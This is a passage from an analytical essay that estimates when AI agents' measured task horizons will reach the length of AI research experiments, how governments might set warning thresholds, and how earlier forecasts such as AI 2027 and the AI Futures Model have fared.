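The choice of doubling time has a much larger effect here than in the benchmark calculation because more doublings remain. For a 2,000-hour cycle, the crossing date is September 2029 at the faster rate and mid-2032 at the slower one. Requiring 80% success would delay those dates by 11 and 21 months respectively, since OpenAI's October curve is flatter than METR's average.

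Even these dates may be somewhat early, since delegated tasks leave out some of the hardest parts of a complete cycle.

### What an error costs in months

If the cycle length, the current horizon, the conversion factor or the reliability multiplier is off by a factor of $f$, the crossing date moves by $d \times \log_2 f$ months, or one doubling time for each factor of two.

This shows which technical disputes matter. METR warned in March 2026 that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models passed most of its tasks. Its own fitting mistake had inflated its estimates of recent horizons by up to a quarter, which would move a crossing date by only about a month. Counting failed human attempts, as ErnestScribbler did, would bring the date forward by one or two months. If METR's baseliners as a group were unusually slow or fast, the horizons would be off by a factor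 of 2.3, which would move the date by 4.3 months.

To rank the larger uncertainties, take a small-scale test of 120 hours, a tenfold conversion factor and 50% success. The crossing is then 19.7 months away. The table changes one input at a time:

| Input | Range | Months to crossing | Spread (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 2.9–6.4 months | 16–35 | 19 |
| Conversion factor | 3–33 | 13–26 | 12 |
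| Cycle length | 50–300 hours | 15–24 | 9 |
| Current horizon | 12–62 hours | 15–24 | 9 |

The low conversion factor is for long experiments in which learning the code matters less, and the high one is Naam's ratio for OpenAI. The success rate is not in the table because choosing one means deciding what to warn of, which further measurement would not settle.

The doubling time has the largest effect on the crossing date only because this crossing is more than five doublings away. Going from the fastest doubling time to the slowest moves the date by about 3.5 months per doubling, while a sixfold range in cycle length moves it by 9.3 months however far away the crossing is. Cycle length therefore matters more for crossings fewer than about three doublings away. In the extreme case of a 40-hour cycle with no corrections, replacing the fastest doubling time with the slowest moves the crossing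 by only two months.

#### Why fast growth makes the cycle length matter less

Suppose one researcher thinks a typical experiment takes 100 hours and another thinks it takes 1,000. When horizons doubled every seven months, their predictions of when the horizon would reach the length of an experiment would have been 23 months apart. At 3.6 months per doubling, the gap is 12 months, and if the doubling time halved again, it would be six.

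A government can therefore estimate when the horizon will reach the cycle length without settling exactly what counts as one experiment. Including the hours spent rejecting other ideas in a small-scale test would change the date by only weeks, and a company's timesheets would be useful even if they were accurate only to within a factor of two. The kind of experiment matters more, because the dates for a variation and a main-run improvement are almost two years apart at the current rate of horizon growth.

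### A simple simulation

A simulation shows how likely the errors are to add up or cancel out, which changing one input at a time doesn't. It draws all the inputs at random, calculates a crossing date and repeats the process many times.

The inputs here are:

- Cycle length: 4–25 hours for a variation, 50–300 for a small-scale test and 300–2,000 for a main-run improvement.
- Current horizon: 12–62 hours.
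- Conversion factor: 3–33.
- Doubling time: 3.6 months with a probability of one half, and 2.9 or 6.4 months with a probability of one quarter each.

The three lengths follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, each with a 10% chance of falling below its range and a 10% chance of falling above it. All draws are independent, and the required success rate is 50%. These distributions are simple enough that the results can be calculated directly, and a large number of random draws would give the same answers.

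| Kind of cycle | 10% chance of crossing by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Already passed | June 2027 | May 2028 |
| Small-scale test | September 2027 | July 2028 | January 2030 |
| Main-run improvement | June 2028 | May 2029 | June 2031 |

For a small-scale test, the range is 11 to 39 months, with a middle value of 21. The late end is further from the middle because the slowest doubling time is much further from 3.6 months than the fastest is.

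The simulation also shows which measurements would narrow the range. If we knew that the doubling time was exactly 3.6 months, the range for a small-scale test would be 11 to 29 months, which is ten months earlier at the late end and unchanged at the early end. If we instead knew all three lengths exactly, the range would be 16 to 35 months.

Sampling the current horizon and the conversion factor independently probably makes the range somewhat too wide. If METR's baseline times are too long, the benchmark horizon is too long and its ratio to the delegated-task horizon is too high, so the two errors cancel in the conversion. A forecaster can avoid this problem by starting from the delegated-task horizon. With a starting value of 2.5 hours, which is probably right to within a factor of two, the range is 14 to 38 months.

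The probabilities are only as reliable as the input ranges, several of which are rough judgments. Someone who gave the 6.4-month doubling time a 50% probability would get much later dates without contradicting any measurement. The simulation also assumes that each doubling time, once drawn, stays constant until the horizon reaches the cycle length.

### If the curve has the wrong shape

If the inputs are wrong, the crossing date moves by a number of months that we can estimate. Assuming the wrong shape for the growth curve can cause a far larger error, because the shape can determine whether the horizon ever reaches the cycle length.

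Suppose that growth is following an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling $K$:

$$H(t) = \frac{K}{1 + (K/H_0 - 1) \times 2^{-t/d}}$$

Here $H_0$ is the starting horizon, and $t$ is the time in months. The 120-hour test with a tenfold conversion factor requires a benchmark horizon of 1,200 hours. Starting from 27 hours, two S-curves with different ceilings compare with steady doubling as follows:

| Growth curve | Horizon after 10.8 months (hours) | Months until 1,200 hours |
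|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 216 | 19.7 |
| Ceiling at 2,000 hours | 197 | 24.4 |
| Ceiling at 1,000 hours | 182 | Never |

After almost eleven months, the lowest of the three horizons would be only 16% below the highest. METR's choice of tasks alone often changes a horizon by a factor of two, so nobody could tell the curves apart by then. But the horizon would reach the cycle length almost five months later with the higher ceiling than with steady doubling, and would never reach it with the lower ceiling.

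Less extreme changes in the shape of the growth curve affect the result about as much as the other inputs do. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach 1,200 hours in 16 months. If growth continued at the present rate for eight months and then returned to a doubling every seven months, as *METR Time Horizons* predicts for 2026 or 2027, the horizon would take 31 months to reach that length.

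The conversion from ability to hours could also change shape. If there were a flat stretch between 40 and 600 hours, like the one Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, the dates for longer cycles could be up to 14 months earlier. A steeper stretch there would delay those dates.

Past data are little help in predicting which of these will happen, because the four growth curves in Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fit the data about equally well.

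The simulation could include the curve's shape by giving each possible shape a probability, but the result would depend mostly on those guesses. If there were a 10% chance that growth levels off below the target, the "90% chance by" column would have no date. A crossing date is therefore more useful as a statement about what happens if the trend continues than as a prediction.

### From a date to a warning

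A government that waits until the horizon equals the cycle length gets no warning. It could instead set an alarm at a fraction of the cycle length. An alarm at a quarter leaves two doublings of the horizon, or 7.2 months at the current rate.

Two delays reduce that time. The first is between a model's release and the publication of its measured horizon. METR can take much longer to publish a result than to run the tests, and it doesn't measure every model. Its horizon page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon.

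The other delay comes from unreleased models, which companies can use in their own research before the public sees them. No public source gives a reliable length for this lead, but OpenAI provides an example. It was already running experiments with its Astra class of models in July 2026, according to OpenAI's September post, four months before METR's November update on public models. (The July versions were still in development, so they may have been weaker than the released model.)

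The lead may be in computing power as well as time. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do. The same model could therefore do more inside the company than in an outside test.

Assuming a measuring delay of one month and a lead of three, the warning from an alarm at a quarter of the target would be:

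| Doubling time (months) | Two doublings (months) | Warning left (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | 10 |
| 3.6 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | None |

When the horizon grows faster, errors in the lengths shift the estimated crossing date by less, but the warning time shortens by the same proportion and the delays don't shrink. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, the horizon would reach the cycle length inside a company about two weeks before the public warning.

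A government that needs a year to respond should therefore set the alarm much lower. With four months of delays, the alarm would need to come 16 months, or 4.4 doublings, before the crossing, which puts it at about 1/22 of the target. For a 120-hour test with a tenfold conversion factor, the alarm would be set at 55 benchmark hours, which public models would reach in about four months at the current rate. Without the conversion factor, it would be set at 5.5 hours, which public models passed months ago.

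#### The missing readings of 2026

No reliable public measurement of the best models' horizons was available between May 8, 2026, when METR announced the 16-hour ceiling, and November 20, when it published its results. At 3.6 months per doubling, those horizons could have more than tripled in that time.

Suppose a government was worried about an 80-hour research cycle and had set its alarm at a task horizon of 20 hours, which a model passed on May 9. At the current doubling time, horizons would reach 80 hours in mid-December. The November update would be the first reliable evidence that a model had passed 20 hours, so the government would have less than four weeks' warning. If unreleased models were three months ahead, a company would already have had an agent at the 80-hour level in September.

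METR anticipated this problem. When it released the expanded task set in January, METR (2026) said it was already working on more long tasks, but results from a harder set took almost ten months. An alarm set at a quarter of a long cycle would face the same difficulty. For the 120-hour test with a tenfold conversion factor, the alarm would be set at 300 benchmark hours. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take 30,000 hours, or 15 years of full-time work for one person.

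Other evidence was available during those months. METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June but couldn't set an upper limit on its abilities, and OpenAI published its first success rates in September. A government could have learned from these results that agents were improving quickly, but not whether they had passed a particular threshold.

Closer access to a company would help, but it may not produce a clear signal. METR's investigation of Anthropic took eleven weeks, or about 70% of a doubling time. METR found that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain.

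A company can also cross a threshold before acknowledging it. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, which is progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. A threshold that depends on judgment like this needs to be set early enough to leave time for disagreement about whether it has been met.

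#### What should set off the alarm

A government also has to decide how to treat uncertain measurements. METR's November figure of 27 hours would not trigger an alarm set at a quarter of a 167-hour cycle, or about 42 hours. But according to Cotra, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A rule based on the top of the interval would have triggered the alarm in February 2026, at least nine months earlier than a rule based on the central estimate.

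The cautious rule will produce more false alarms, especially when a benchmark has few hard tasks left, because the intervals then become very wide. It may still be the better choice for a light first response, such as requiring a company to report its internal success rates. For a heavier response, such as restricting what the company can run, a government could reasonably wait for the central estimate.

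Another option is to test agents on complete research cycles and raise the alarm once their success rate reaches a low threshold. At METR's average slope, an agent whose horizon is a quarter of the cycle length would complete about 23% of cycles. If an agent completed 10%, its horizon would have to double 3.7 times to reach a 50% success rate, which would take about 13 months at the current doubling time.

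This alarm doesn't require timing people, and it needs no conversion factor because it measures research directly. If the company tested its unreleased models and reported the results promptly, the alarm would also avoid most of the delays. The tests would have to cover many different experiments, since agents tend to pass or fail the same task consistently. An agent that can complete 10% of such experiments would have a 12% chance of completing none in a set of 20. Checking 20 attempts would take experts 240 hours at 12 hours each, or 800 hours at 40 hours each.

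## Published projections and how they have fared

Since March 2025, forecasters have published dates based on METR's time horizons. Each had to choose a required horizon, which is the benchmark horizon an AI would need to do some real job. Their choices range from one month of work to ten years.

### A month of work

METR made the first of these projections in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimating when AI would reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. It chose a month partly because the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for the same task would surpass humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. METR also reasoned that new employees start to become useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might learn a company's context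 as a new hire does. If so, the part of the conversion factor that comes from unfamiliar code would shrink at about that point.

METR's central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only models from 2024 and 2025 moved the date to 2027 or even late 2026, but METR had little confidence in this version because it relied on seven models. Neither version allowed for changes in the trend or for differences between benchmark tasks and real work, which METR considered the largest sources of uncertainty.

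On the current trend, the 50% horizon would reach 167 hours in August 2027. METR's central estimate of mid-2029 therefore looks almost two years too late, and the estimate it trusted less looks about right. Extending the seven-month doubling trend backward from mid-2029 gives a horizon of about six and a half hours in November 2026, a quarter of what Kinniment and colleagues measured on harder tasks.

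### AI 2027 and its allowances

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast to use time horizons, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

The dates came from a supporting study, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does all the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition doesn't include choosing which experiments to run, so a superhuman coder could still need a person to start every research cycle.

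Their simpler method extended METR's trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, measured by how long the best people would take. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale, a conversion factor of 20, because METR's contractors are slower and its tasks are cleaner. (OpenAI's data suggest a factor of 7 to 12 at 50% success.) Jurkovic required a horizon of only a month and a half.

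The table shows what these choices imply with their initial doubling time of 4.5 months and a 2,000-hour working year. It leaves out any help from AI along the way.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Required 80% horizon | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Doublings from 15 minutes | 16.3 | 10.0 |
| Arrival with steady doublings | April 2031 | December 2028 |
| Arrival if each doubling takes 10% less time | April 2028 | August 2027 |

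The required horizons differ by a factor of 80. Growing by that much takes more than two years if the doublings are steady, but only eight months if they accelerate. Lifland and Jurkovic gave the two kinds of growth similar probabilities. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than the public does.

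Their published medians were both 2027, earlier than most of the dates in the table, because the full model assumed that AI would increasingly speed up research before it could do all the coding. Lifland moved his median to 2029 a month later, after feedback.

#### Adding up the gaps

The other method started from METR's RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to match the best human scores on it in about 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 rate, each gap would take to close. FutureSearch's forecasters made their own estimates.

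| Gap | Lifland (months) | Jurkovic (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks at 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to frontier companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

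These are median estimates, and most have very wide ranges. FutureSearch gave the smallest allowance for longer tasks but the largest for everything else. It differed most from the others on work without outside feedback, where METR's benchmark also provides the least evidence. The resulting medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

Coordination was one of FutureSearch's concerns. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* points out that even a well-defined project requires deciding which approach to try first, how to divide the work among agents and how to combine the results.

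One critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at predicting which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. One reply is that it was more obvious with earlier benchmarks that solving them would not be nearly enough. The objection still seems strong, because a list of gaps can only include those someone has thought of. An allowance for "anything else" helps, but its size is a guess.

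### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a new model to predict when a company will have an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all of its human coders. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecaster extends METR's horizon trend and guesses which horizon an automated coder needs. The model converts that horizon into effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by gains in software efficiency, and simulates when a company will reach that level. In the simulation, growth in chips and staff may slow, AI may speed up research, and horizon doublings may get easier.

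The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's estimates, the five-year difference came from these changes:

- The old model had greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. It ignored the way each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and a programming error made the problem worse. Correcting this added about two years.
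- Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about one year.
- Counting experiment compute as an input to research, alongside labor, added about one year.
- Revised estimates of other inputs, mainly about time horizons, added about one year. Only 0.6 years of this came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's lead author, called METR's trend the best single source of evidence but was nervous about relying on it. He did not know whether an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or 100 years. The growth curve mattered almost as much as the required horizon. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, replacing accelerating growth with steady growth moved the model's date from 2029 to 2034. Steady growth with a doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

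In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo had cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive, and had shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. The median date for an automated coder moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Cutting the requirement by a factor of three removes 1.6 doublings, which saves just over six months at four months per doubling. The shorter doubling time saves much more, about 16 months, because a one-year horizon is almost eleven doublings away from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of just over an hour, and each doubling takes a month and a half less.

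The change in the required horizon is harder to justify than the change in the doubling time, because METR had published new measurements of growth but nobody had measured the horizon an automated coder needs. Opus 4.6 may have shown that models were more useful than their horizons suggested, which would be a good reason to lower the requirement. But METR's measurement already reflected some of the model's improvement, so a forecaster who also lowers the requirement risks counting that part twice.

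### A model without time horizons

Kwa left time horizons out of the model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). One reason was that the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on how quickly horizon doublings get easier. Kwa doubted that anyone could estimate this input well, because the time horizon is too poorly defined. The simpler model has eight inputs instead of 33.

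It predicts the fraction $f$ of AI research tasks that AI can do. If $E$ is effective compute and $E_{50}$ is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks, then

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{E}{E_{50}}\right)^{v}$$

where $v$ controls how quickly more capable models take over more tasks. This is the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR fits to success rates. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of $99^{1/v}$.

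Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2 for $1/v$ implies that effective compute must grow by a factor of about 1,000 to 240 million for AI to go from doing half of the tasks to doing 99% of them. At the start of 2026, Kwa estimated that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If that rate continued and AI could already do half of the tasks in January 2026, it would reach 99% in 2.7 to 7.5 years, between late 2028 and mid-2033. The full model starts from 25–50% automation and includes a slowdown in compute growth and a speedup in research from automation. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

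At 99% automation, people would still do 1% of the work. If that share were the same in every project, it would be a little over an hour of a 120-hour small-scale test. That hour might include deciding whether to believe the result, so even this milestone would not guarantee that agents could complete whole research cycles alone.

Kwa made several deliberately cautious assumptions. For example, AI never automates everything in the model, and the model does not treat research judgment as a separate skill that might suddenly become superhuman. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on its exact dates. The model has no track record, because AI did so little AI research before 2025 that there are almost no past data to test it against.

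### From horizons to speed-ups

By August 2026 AI Futures was also looking for alternatives. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which finite horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. They added that people disagreed strongly about whether horizon growth would accelerate, which could lead to "vastly different predictions".

The required horizon could be either very long or surprisingly short. An engineer's job has no natural length and may depend on years of accumulated knowledge, which an AI that completes separate month-long tasks may still lack. But Cotra suggested in March that most long software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks. If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

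Cotra thought that splitting a long project into shorter tasks probably would not fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. If the same ratio applied to a 775-hour main-run improvement, the longest single task would be about 260 hours of planning. An agent's task horizon would need 1.6 fewer doublings to reach that length, so the crossing date would come almost six months earlier.

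#### Extrapolating the speed-up

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is $U$ now, an automated coder corresponds to $U^*$, and uplift minus one doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$d \times \log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U-1}$$

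Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Under these estimates, uplift minus one would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The next table changes one of these estimates at a time.

| Estimate changed | Arrival |
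|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the figure from the full AI Futures Model, adds less than four months. In the horizon method, raising the requirement from one month to 100 years would add more than three years, even at four months per doubling. The new threshold therefore does matter less, as claimed.

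Measuring the present uplift is now a bigger problem. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, while METR found 1.04 to 1.2 in a study but warned that these figures were probably too low. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers declined to take part, or left out work they expected AI to speed up. Many also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR now considers this kind of experiment unreliable. Time horizons can at least be measured on a fixed set of tasks, an advantage that AI Futures acknowledges.

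*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also added a forecast based on AI companies' revenue and combined all three methods. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date when he used his own estimates. But the update acknowledges that the authors may have unconsciously chosen estimates that confirmed their existing views, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

### Superhuman researchers in 2027

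Three months later, Lifland and colleagues predicted that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

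The largest reason was the 1.7-fold speed-up they inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive version of the model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Projected arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research judgment | July–September 2027 |
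| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per unit of capability | July–December 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

None of the four simple extrapolations starts from a time horizon. Several rely heavily on information from Anthropic, so the five rows are not fully independent of one another. The last method treats METR's estimate as correct, although METR would not have been surprised if the total speed-up, including from causes other than AI, were as low as 1.3 times. The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they said the modeling might contain errors.

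Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in August showing Claude Opus 5 matching human experts on research judgment that a program can check. The results are encouraging about AI's ability to predict which of several experiments will work, but its ability to choose a question worth studying is harder to check.

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He argues that many people were reacting late to what AI companies had already said about their own progress, and warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027.

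A superhuman researcher could presumably complete any research cycle, so if one arrived by the end of 2027, agents could complete main-run improvements by then. The simulation based on time horizons gave agents only a 10% chance of doing so by June 2028, because it assumed each doubling time stayed constant.

### OpenAI's target and a survey of academics

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would work under human supervision, so this goal is less demanding than the superhuman researcher. In fall 2025, OpenAI announced its previous goal, a research intern by September 2026, and it says it met that deadline. This is some evidence for the company's schedule, though OpenAI judged its success by its own measurements.

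As a rough projection, the delegated-task horizon would grow from OpenAI's 2.2 hours in October 2026 to 58 hours by March 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or to 23 hours if it doubled every five months. At the faster rate, agents could complete about half of the shortest small-scale tests unaided. They would still fail most longer experiments, so an AI that could carry out main-run improvements alone by that date would be well ahead of the trend.

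A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, gave much later dates for a broader milestone, artificial general intelligence. The median date was 2047 when this was defined as machines outperforming humans at every possible task without help, and 2116 under another definition. The answers also varied greatly depending on whether respondents were asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or in which year it would reach a given probability.

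Some of the difference comes from the question, because AI could run machine-learning experiments long before it surpassed people at every task, including physical ones. But the AI Futures authors also chose a very broad milestone, the automation of all white-collar work, and they think it could well arrive before 2028. The gap of about 20 years therefore probably reflects some real disagreement, perhaps about whether automated AI research would quickly produce AI that can do everything else. The survey is weak evidence about today's trend because the academics answered before METR had published any time horizons. The AI Futures authors also doubt that most experts have thought much about such forecasts.

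### How the predictions have held up

#### *AI 2027*

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what happened in its first year. It calculated a pace for each measurable prediction, with 100% meaning that actual progress matched the scenario. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of actual progress covered about eight months of the scenario. By July 2026, newer data had raised the overall estimate to about 75%.

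The overall grade depends on how one averages the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped the predictions by subject, but averaging them individually would already have given 75% in February. By August, different metrics and ways of combining them gave 70–90%. The authors also graded their own work, although they published the individual predictions and results.

OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion a year. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. AI's contribution to research was well behind the prediction, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

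Actual progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model. But the originally published graph showed a faster curve because of an error, and actual progress was only 66% as fast as that curve.

The comparison had changed again by November, when the AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment was five months ahead of the scenario. Nobody had observed research speed-ups directly at either date, so some of this reversal may reflect changes in the estimates rather than in actual progress.

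#### Cotra's forecast

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

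The November reading of 27 hours is much closer to the forecast Cotra had abandoned. At the current rate, the horizon would be about 40 hours at the end of December, at the upper end of the January range. So the original forecast was probably somewhat low, but the revision seems to have overcorrected.

Some of the difference may not be forecasting error, but it is hard to be sure because METR changed the tasks. Cotra's revised guess referred to the kinds of tasks in the old set, and three doublings from 12 hours would have come to almost 100 hours. Cotra had also warned that METR might be unable to measure such a long horizon.

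#### Where the larger errors came from

Forecasts of the horizon itself have done fairly well over a year or so. Dates for automating a job have moved much further, as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians show:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
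| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's date moved about five years earlier in less than a year, even though the final milestone is harder. Revisions this large mean that any single date deserves little confidence. They also went in both directions, so there is no consistent bias to correct for.

Much of the movement in the projections came from changed estimates of how AI would affect research, which a time horizon does not measure. The choice of required horizon affects them more predictably. The next table applies the published requirements to today's trend, with a starting 80% horizon of 5.4 hours (or 27 hours at 50%) that doubles every 3.6 months.

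| Required horizon | Date on today's trend |
|---|---|
| METR, 2025: 1 month at 50% | August 2027 |
| Jurkovic, 2025: 1.5 months at 80% | June 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026: 1 year at 80% | May 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, before April 2026: 3 years at 80% | November 2029 |
| Lifland, 2025: 10 years at 80% | May 2030 |

If growth stays steady, changing the required horizon from a month to ten years moves the projected date by less than three years, so a mistaken requirement has a limited effect. The forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 depends on much faster growth. If an automated coder needs a one-year 80% horizon, public models' horizons would have to double every 1.6 months on average to reach it by the end of 2027, or every two months if companies' unreleased models are three months ahead.

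At 1.6 months per doubling, the 50% horizon would be around 340 hours in May 2027, compared with 86 hours at the current rate. That fourfold difference is larger than the usual error from METR's choice of tasks, so METR could tell the two rates apart with a new measurement if it had enough tasks of that length. If growth sped up gradually, the difference would take longer to appear.
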